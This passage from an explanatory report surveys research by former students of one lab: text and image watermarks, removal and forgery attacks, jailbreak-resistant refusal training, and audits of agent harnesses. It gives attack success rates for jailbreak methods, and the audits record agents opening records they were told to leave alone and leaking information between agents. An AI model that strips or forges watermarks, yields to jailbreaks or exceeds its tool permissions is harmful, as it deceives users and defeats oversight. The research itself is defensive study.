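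An outsider who sees enough watermarked text can learn part of a fixed list more easily than part of one that keeps changing. They could then try to remove the watermark, or forge it in text that the model never wrote. Zhao and colleagues accept this risk because they consider robustness the most important property in practice, and they suggest replacing the list from time to time. In the thesis, Zhao simulated an evader who knew the entire list. Detection became less reliable, but the quality of the text also dropped sharply. A company that worries more about forgery can make the list depend on more of the preceding tokens, but the watermark then tolerates fewer edits.

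### The permute-and-flip decoder

Zhao's other text watermark works through the random choice a decoder already makes, rather than changing what the model is likely to write, as a green list does. It uses permute-and-flip, which Ryan McKenna and Daniel Sheldon introduced in 2020 as a differentially private way to pick one option from many, such as the most common illness in a hospital's records. *Permute-and-Flip* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2024) uses this method to pick the next token.

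The program first shuffles the vocabulary. It then goes through the tokens in that order and flips a biased coin for each one. The coin lands heads with probability

e^((s − s_max)/T),

where s is the token's score, s_max is the highest score of any token, and T is the temperature. The program picks the first token whose coin lands heads. The top token's coin always does, so the search never goes past it.

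Suppose permute-and-flip chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 1, with T = 1. Half the time, the better token comes first and is chosen immediately. The other half, the weaker token comes first, and its coin lands heads with probability e^−1, or 37%. Permute-and-flip therefore picks the weaker token 18% of the time and the better one 82%, whereas ordinary sampling picks the better one only 73% of the time. Ordinary sampling is equivalent to drawing a fresh random token after every tails, so a rejected token can come up again, while permute-and-flip gives each token only one chance. As the gap between the scores grows, the probability of picking the weaker token approaches half of what it is under ordinary sampling.

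A decoder that always takes the top token would score better still, but a tiny change in the scores could completely change which token it picks. By the standard measure, permute-and-flip is exactly as stable as ordinary sampling. If every score changes by at most d, the logarithm of any token's probability changes by at most 2d/T. Scores change in the privacy setting when one person's data enter or leave the dataset, and they might change in a language model because someone tampered with the training data or the prompt. Zhao and colleagues hope that stability will help against such attacks, but their experiments are about text quality and watermarks.

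They describe the decoder as "never worse than any other decoder", which is stronger than what the theorem supports. McKenna and Sheldon proved that if an equally stable method gives a higher average score than permute-and-flip in one situation, it must give a lower one in another. Another method could still be better on the scores that language models usually produce. The claim holds in every situation only against ordinary sampling at the same temperature. In the two-token example, lowering T to 0.67 makes ordinary sampling also pick the better token 82% of the time, but raises its stability bound from 2d to about 3d. The advantage of permute-and-flip therefore matters only to someone who needs the stability.

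The theorem also concerns the score of one token at a time, and a series of high-scoring tokens does not always make good writing. When Llama-2-7B always chose the highest-scoring token, more than half of its five-token sequences were repeats.

### The watermark in the random noise

In 2021, Zeyu Ding and colleagues found an equivalent form of permute-and-flip. In this form, the program divides each token's score by T, adds random noise from an exponential distribution, and takes the token with the highest total. To make a watermark, Zhao and colleagues replace each token's noise with −log r, where r is a random-looking number between 0 and 1 computed from the secret key, the candidate token and the last few tokens.

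Someone with the key can recompute r for every token in a suspect text and add up −log r. The values average 1 in ordinary text and more in watermarked text, because tokens with more noise are more likely to be chosen. If the model had ten equally good options, the average is about 2.9. In the two-token example it is about 1.37, so 200 such tokens add up to about 274 instead of 200, a difference of more than five standard deviations. If the model had only one reasonable option, the average stays at 1 and the watermark can't be detected. The distribution of the sum in ordinary text is known exactly as long as no short sequence of tokens repeats, so the owner can choose the false-alarm rate in advance.

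Nobody can tell the choice of a single token from a random one without the key, but once the key is fixed, the same preceding tokens and scores always lead to the same choice. Students in Wang's fall 2025 course had this problem with a closely related method, Scott Aaronson's Gumbel watermark, which does the same for ordinary sampling. Wang (2025) recounts in *Lecture 16 Watermarking GenAI (Part 3) and Beyond* that they applied it to DNA sequences, and some of their programs generated only four different sequences, or just one. Starting with some truly random tokens increased the variety.

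The next table compares the watermarks on Llama-2-7B at T = 1, again with a 1% false alarm rate. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, here Llama-2-13B, predicts the text.

| Method | Web text: detected | Web text: perplexity | Answers: detected | Answers: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, no watermark | – | 15.3 | – | 2.4 |
| Permute-and-flip, no watermark | – | 10.8 | – | 2.3 |
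| Kirchenbauer's green lists | 99% | 20.6 | 60% | 3.0 |
| Gumbel watermark | 99% | 14.1 | 86% | 2.4 |
| Permute-and-flip watermark | 98% | 10.3 | 81% | 2.4 |

On web text, permute-and-flip gave the lowest perplexity with almost no loss of detection. On answers to questions, which are closer to what people ask of a chatbot, the Gumbel watermark was easier to detect at about the same perplexity. Switching decoders also changed perplexity on web text far less than lowering the temperature did. Going from a temperature of 1 to 0.8 cut the Gumbel watermark's perplexity from 14.1 to 4.7, while detection fell by less than one percentage point. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the methods on web text over a range of temperatures, and permute-and-flip still had the best balance of detection and perplexity. Its text was slightly more repetitive than the Gumbel watermark's.

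### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Barak and colleagues proved in 2024 that an attacker can erase any watermark by making many small random changes, provided that the attacker can tell which changes preserve quality and that the changes soon remove all traces of the original text. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested this attack in practice in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). All the altered texts kept traces of the original after hundreds of edits, and the best automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, and in 10% it did so with quality that people found acceptable. These results are encouraging for watermarks, but they cover only one slow kind of attack. In Zhao's own tests, a single rewrite by another model often did more damage.

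In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten watermarks against twelve attacks on one platform, because earlier researchers had used set-ups that were hard to compare. They found that a watermark's robustness depends on the details of its design, which fits the difference between fixed and changing green lists. Researchers still use Unigram-Watermark for comparison. *MarkSec* (2026), for example, includes it in attacks on watermarked Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

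Newer designs may avoid the choice between robustness and secrecy. Wang (2025), in *Lecture 14 Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, rates Unigram-Watermark as more robust to edits than changing green lists, but does not rate either it or permute-and-flip for security. He gives good marks for both robustness and security to a 2024 watermark by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, which uses error-correcting codes. Their watermark survives edits, and nobody can detect it without the key.

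Wang put an objection to the same class: a watermark identifies only the models that carry it, and better codes don't change that. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer controls the decoder and can leave the watermark out. Wang responded by listing other uses for watermarks, beginning with Zhao's original one, catching people who copy a model through its answers.

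## The graduates' work at other institutions, 2023–2026

At UC Berkeley, Xuandong Zhao joined Dawn Song, a computer security researcher who had sat on Zhao's thesis committee. At first Zhao kept working on watermarks, often with Wang. In December 2024, Zhao, Wang and Lei Li taught a tutorial on watermarking at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Since then, most of Zhao's papers have been about how models behave.

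### Definitions for watermarks

Researchers had been using several definitions of a watermark that does not harm quality. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers on watermarks for text, images, audio and video and organized these definitions. Wang, Li and Song are among its 14 authors.

The weakest guarantee is low distortion, which green lists provide. Each token's probabilities change only a little, but the changes can add up over a long text. A distortion-free watermark does not change the probabilities of any single response, but it can reduce variety across responses. A model asked for pictures of pets might draw only dogs under one key and only cats under another, and nobody who sees a single picture would notice. The student programs that kept generating the same few DNA sequences had this problem. The strongest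 guarantee is undetectability. Without the key, no efficient program can tell the watermarked model from the ordinary one, however many responses it requests. So no quality score that a computer can calculate efficiently will show a loss, because a score that did would detect the watermark.

To limit false alarms, the review requires that any given text have at most a chosen small probability of being flagged under a random key. This covers every text, however unusual its style. But like the guarantee in Zhao's thesis, it gives a writer no assurance once a company has fixed its key.

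Robustness and unforgeability, two other desirable properties of a watermark, conflict. A robust detector still recognizes a text after small edits. A watermark is unforgeable if nobody without the key can produce a marked text that the model didn't write word for word. But anyone can change a few words in a harmless marked answer to make it offensive, and a robust detector will attribute the result to the model. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend one watermark with a tolerant test for finding AI-generated content and a separate, strict test for blaming a company for what its model wrote.

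They conclude that watermarks are useful but not a complete solution because not every model carries one, as Wang later told the class. For open models, they suggest training the watermark into the model's parameters, which nobody yet knew how to do well. They also warn that a company could hide a user's identity in every image, and anyone with the detector could then unmask that user's anonymous social media account.

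### An undetectable watermark for images

According to the computer science bibliography dblp, Zhao, Wang and others published a paper in 2024 showing that invisible image watermarks can be removed. A newer watermark from Berkeley is much harder to remove without visibly damaging the image.

Many image models start from random noise and clean it up step by step until a picture appears. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the noise consists of 16,384 numbers drawn from a bell curve centered at zero, so each is equally likely to be positive or negative. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) embed a watermark by choosing the signs of these numbers and leaving their sizes random. The signs come from a code whose strings look like coin flips to anyone without the secret key. Christ and Gunn introduced this kind of code in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*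 (2024) and used it to watermark text.

In the main tests, the key contains nearly 16,000 secret groups of three positions and specifies, for each group, whether the product of the signs at those positions should be positive or negative. About half the products match the key in an unmarked picture, compared with about 95% in freshly generated watermarked noise. The program leaves some mismatches so that an outsider can't work out the groups with ordinary algebra.

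The detector runs the model backward to estimate the noise behind a picture, then checks the signs. If editing the picture has made 20% of the signs wrong, about 60% of the groups still match, or some 9,400. An unmarked picture would have about 7,900 matches, with a standard deviation of 63. The actual detector also gives more weight to numbers far from zero, whose signs are more reliable. Its owner can choose the false-alarm rate in advance, and a theorem guarantees that rate.

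Gunn and colleagues compared their watermark with eight others. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, unmarked pictures from one set of prompts scored 63.5 and pictures with their watermark scored 63.7. Two earlier watermarks that also alter the starting noise, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, scored 68.7 and 69.9. Gaussian Shading also made the pictures less varied. In its pictures of a rose breaking through ice, the flower was always in the same place. The researchers then trained a neural network on 15,000 pictures to recognize each watermark without the key. On new pictures, the network was right every time for all the other watermarks but half the time for theirs, which is no better than guessing.

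The watermark also survived most of the ten kinds of attack tested. JPEG compression heavy enough to visibly blur the pictures lowered detection only from 100% to 94%. The watermark was the most robust of the three that affected image quality least. It can carry a 512-bit message, enough for a user ID or a digital signature, or about 2,500 bits if nobody attacks the picture.

The tested version is less secret than "undetectable" suggests. With groups of three, a brute-force search for the pattern takes roughly 270 million steps, which a computer can do easily. Gunn and colleagues say that groups of seven would be better for secrecy, and the search would then take about 2 × 10^25 steps. But larger groups are more fragile, because one wrong sign makes the whole product wrong. With groups of seven, the number of matches in the example with 20% wrong signs would be about 3 standard deviations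 above normal, instead of 24. The experiments therefore show robustness and practical invisibility, but not robustness together with cryptographic secrecy. Gunn and colleagues advise against using the present version where secrecy is critical.

The code came from cryptography and Gunn, not from Wang's laboratory. But the overall approach resembles Zhao's permute-and-flip watermark, because both replace a generator's random numbers with numbers that depend on a key.

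### Training models to refuse

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. While still working with Wang and Li, Zhao published a jailbreaking paper whose results suggest that such safety training can be fragile. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) examined a common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), as a possible cause of this fragility.

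DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In safety training, the better answer is a refusal and the worse one is harmful. Let r_s be the factor by which training has so far changed the probability of the refusal, and r_h the same factor for the harmful answer. The size of the next training step is proportional to

r_h^β / (r_s^β + r_h^β),

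where β is a setting, 0.5 in these experiments. At the start, this fraction is 0.5. Suppose that the harmful answer has become 10,000 times less likely, while the refusal is no more likely than before. The fraction is now about 0.01, so training has almost stopped without teaching the model to refuse. The lost probability may have gone to some other answer, which could also be harmful.

The new method, DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal), separates the two goals. One objective directly raises the probability of a refusal, and its training signal doesn't weaken as harmful answers become rarer. Its training examples include prompts followed by the opening words of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to stop and refuse even after it has begun to comply. The other objective lowers the probability of harmful answers in steps proportional to r_h^β / (r_h^β + 1). These steps shrink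 as harmful answers become rarer, because steps that didn't shrink would badly damage the model's other abilities. Harmless tasks get 80% of the weight in training, to keep the model useful.

A second version, W-DOOR, puts more weight on words that are important for refusing, such as "cannot". It divides each token's probability in a safety-trained model by its probability in the original model and uses the fifth root of the result as the weight. A token that is 32 times as likely in the safety-trained model gets a weight of 2.

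The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The first four columns of numbers give the share of attacks that succeeded. GCG and AutoDAN are automated searches for wording that makes a model comply. XSTest is a set of questions for detecting excessive caution.

| Training | Harmful opening supplied | GCG | AutoDAN | Long conversation | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 31% | 20% | 52% | 41% |
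| DPO | 21% | 13% | 14% | 52% | 46% |
| Refusal training alone | 7% | 14% | 14% | 51% | 40% |
| DOOR | 6% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 41% |
| W-DOOR | 3% | 9% | 9% | 45% | 44% |
| Representation Rerouting | 34% | 5% | 0% | 21% | 40% |

Both new versions beat DPO on every attack. Against supplied openings, however, most of the improvement came from refusal training alone, which other researchers had proposed in 2024. Representation Rerouting, an older method that changes a model's internal activity, did much better on the other three attacks, but Zhao and colleagues tested a ready-made model that wasn't trained on the same data. DOOR hardly helped in long conversations where an attacker approaches the harmful request gradually. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contained no such conversations. W-DOOR did reduce the success rate of these attacks from 55% to 35% on the smaller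 Gemma-2-2B.

All the authors were at Berkeley, and the method draws little on Wang's work. It is based on an analysis of training steps and comes with no theorem about how often attacks will succeed. Attackers choose their prompts freely, so the data don't follow the kind of fixed distribution that many of the laboratory's guarantees rely on.

### Agents and judges

An AI agent can do harm even when its final answer is fine, for example by opening a confidential file along the way. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and permissions and passes messages between agents. Their test has 210 tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and law. The requests are all harmless, but each task includes tools and records that the agents must leave alone. The agents work with simulated services, and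 the test program logs every tool call, file access and message, so the test doesn't rely on the agents' own reports.

Each run receives a score of

S × (0.7·C + 0.15·V + 0.15·P),

where S measures obedience to the safety rules, C how much of the task the agents completed, V whether their individual actions were valid, and P how well they coped with disturbances such as tool errors or instructions hidden in a document. All four range from 0 to 1. Multiplying by S means that good work can't fully make up for broken rules. But S is itself an average over tools, records and the flow of information. Agents that leaked information at every opportunity and were otherwise perfect would still score 0.67, so a hospital should look at the separate scores.

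Across ten combinations of models and harnesses, Liu and colleagues found that completing a task often didn't mean completing it safely. Violations accumulated as runs got longer. Most involved access to records or information passed between agents, and teams of agents had more ways to go wrong than single agents. Zhao was one of eleven authors. A group at UC Santa Barbara led the project, but not the one Wang had run there.

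Zhao has also worked on models that grade other models' answers. Such judges can be swayed by a remark like "90% of people choose B". In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to train models to resist such remarks. (The first author is Qian Wang of the National University of Singapore, not Yu-Xiang Wang.) They add a claim about majority opinion to each training question and make it right exactly half the time, so that following it is no better than guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point. If the claim is wrong, resisting it earns a bonus of γ₁ and following it loses γ₁. If the claim is right, following it earns no bonus, and a wrong answer loses γ₂.

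Wang and colleagues argue that the best strategy is then to ignore the crowd, which is true for a model that can identify the correct answer. But with two options, a model that would otherwise guess at random gains (2γ₁ − γ₂)/2 points on average by choosing against the crowd instead of with it. The crowd's opinion is useless to that model only if γ₂ = 2γ₁.

On test questions with misleading remarks, the training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 70% to 83%. It also helped against irrelevant distractions, which were not part of the training. Results on the 246 validation questions were more mixed. Accuracy rose from 66% to 81% without any remark, but only from 63% to 69% with a false majority claim. The false claim lowered the trained model's accuracy by 12 points and the untrained model's by 3. The trained model changed its answers slightly less often, but much of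 its gain seems to come from answering the questions better in general.

The goal is that a remark should not change the probability of any answer. This has the same form as differential privacy with ε = 0, with the remark in place of a person's data. But the paper reports only tests of this property, not a proven bound, and it contains no evidence that the idea came from Wang's work.

Most of Zhao's recent work is with Song, the new host. As of February 2026, dblp listed 22 preprints from 2025 and 2026 under Zhao's name. Song co-authored 18 of them, and Yu-Xiang Wang co-authored none. At least one of the other four, on recognizing dirty tableware, is probably by someone else with the same name. Zhao and Wang still published together in 2025, on projects they had begun earlier.

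Zhao also mentors researchers through MATS. Zhao's MATS profile lists responsible and reliable generative AI as a focus but doesn't include views on how dangerous AI might become. In the paper on refusals, Zhao and colleagues write that jailbreaks and misuse pose "significant risks" as language models enter critical domains. Their stated concern is people misusing models, rather than AI escaping human control.

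### Steering a model as it writes

Ming Yin's move to Princeton was less of a change, because Yin's host there, Mengdi Wang, had already co-authored several of Yin's papers with Yu-Xiang Wang during the doctorate. At Princeton, Yin applied reinforcement learning to a language model's decoder.

*Transfer Q\** (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. A program trained on human preferences scores the finished answer, and that score is the reward. Q\* is the expected reward of choosing a token if the best possible policy then finishes the answer. Nobody knows that policy, so an earlier method, Controlled Decoding, lets the original model finish instead. This can undervalue a token that would lead a better model to a good answer. Transfer Q\* finishes the answer with a model already trained toward the desired reward.

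For each new token, the program takes ten candidates, has the trained model complete the answer after each one, and scores the results. It then chooses among the candidates with

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(Q/α),

where Q is the score and α controls how strongly it counts. Suppose that two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% and scores of 0.2 and 1.2. At α = 1, the second token's probability rises to 64%. As with a green list, the program adds a bonus to a token's score, but here the bonus depends on expected quality instead of a secret key. If the available model was trained for a different reward, a further formula reweights its completions to correct for the difference.

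This takes a lot of computing. If every completion runs to the end, a 200-token answer requires about 200,000 tokens of trial completions.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested Transfer Q* on models with about 7 billion parameters. Its average reward was up to 1.45 times that of Controlled Decoding. They also had GPT-4 compare answers to 300 prompts in each of three set-ups. Transfer Q* won or tied 65% to 67% of the time against Controlled Decoding and 70% to 77% against a DPO-trained model. Because these rates include ties, two equally good methods could each score above 50%. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, for example, each would score 60%. The tests also used an approximation of Controlled Decoding because its code was not available.

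The link to Yin's thesis is clearest in the theory. The main theorem bounds v* − v, the same difference between the best policy's expected reward and the algorithm's that Yin had studied in offline reinforcement learning. Leaving out a term that can only make it smaller, the bound is

v* − v ≤ β · KL(ρ*, ρ₀),

where ρ* is the best policy for whole answers, ρ₀ is the original model, KL measures how far apart they are, and β is how strongly training held the improved model close to the original. The bound is useful if β is tiny or if the original model is already close to the best. For long answers it can be very loose. If the best answer has 200 tokens, each with a 50% chance under the original model, KL is about 139. With β = 0.1, the bound is then about 14, which says nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

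The method also keeps the decoder near a model whose behavior is known, which loosely resembles pessimism. But it doesn't use the thesis's central technique of subtracting a penalty for having few records, and the bound doesn't improve with more data. Yin was the third of seven authors, and the two lead authors were at the University of Maryland.

Yin also kept working with Yu-Xiang Wang. In 2024 they published NetworkGym, a simulator for testing reinforcement learning on network traffic. That year, Yin and Mengdi Wang published a theory of speculative decoding, which saves time by having a small model draft tokens and a large one check them. In September 2026, Yu-Xiang Wang's laboratory announced papers on topics that included speculative decoding and alignment at the time of use, both of which Yin had taken up at Princeton.

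Zhu's and Redberg's job titles at TikTok and Northeastern don't show whether either still works on differential privacy.
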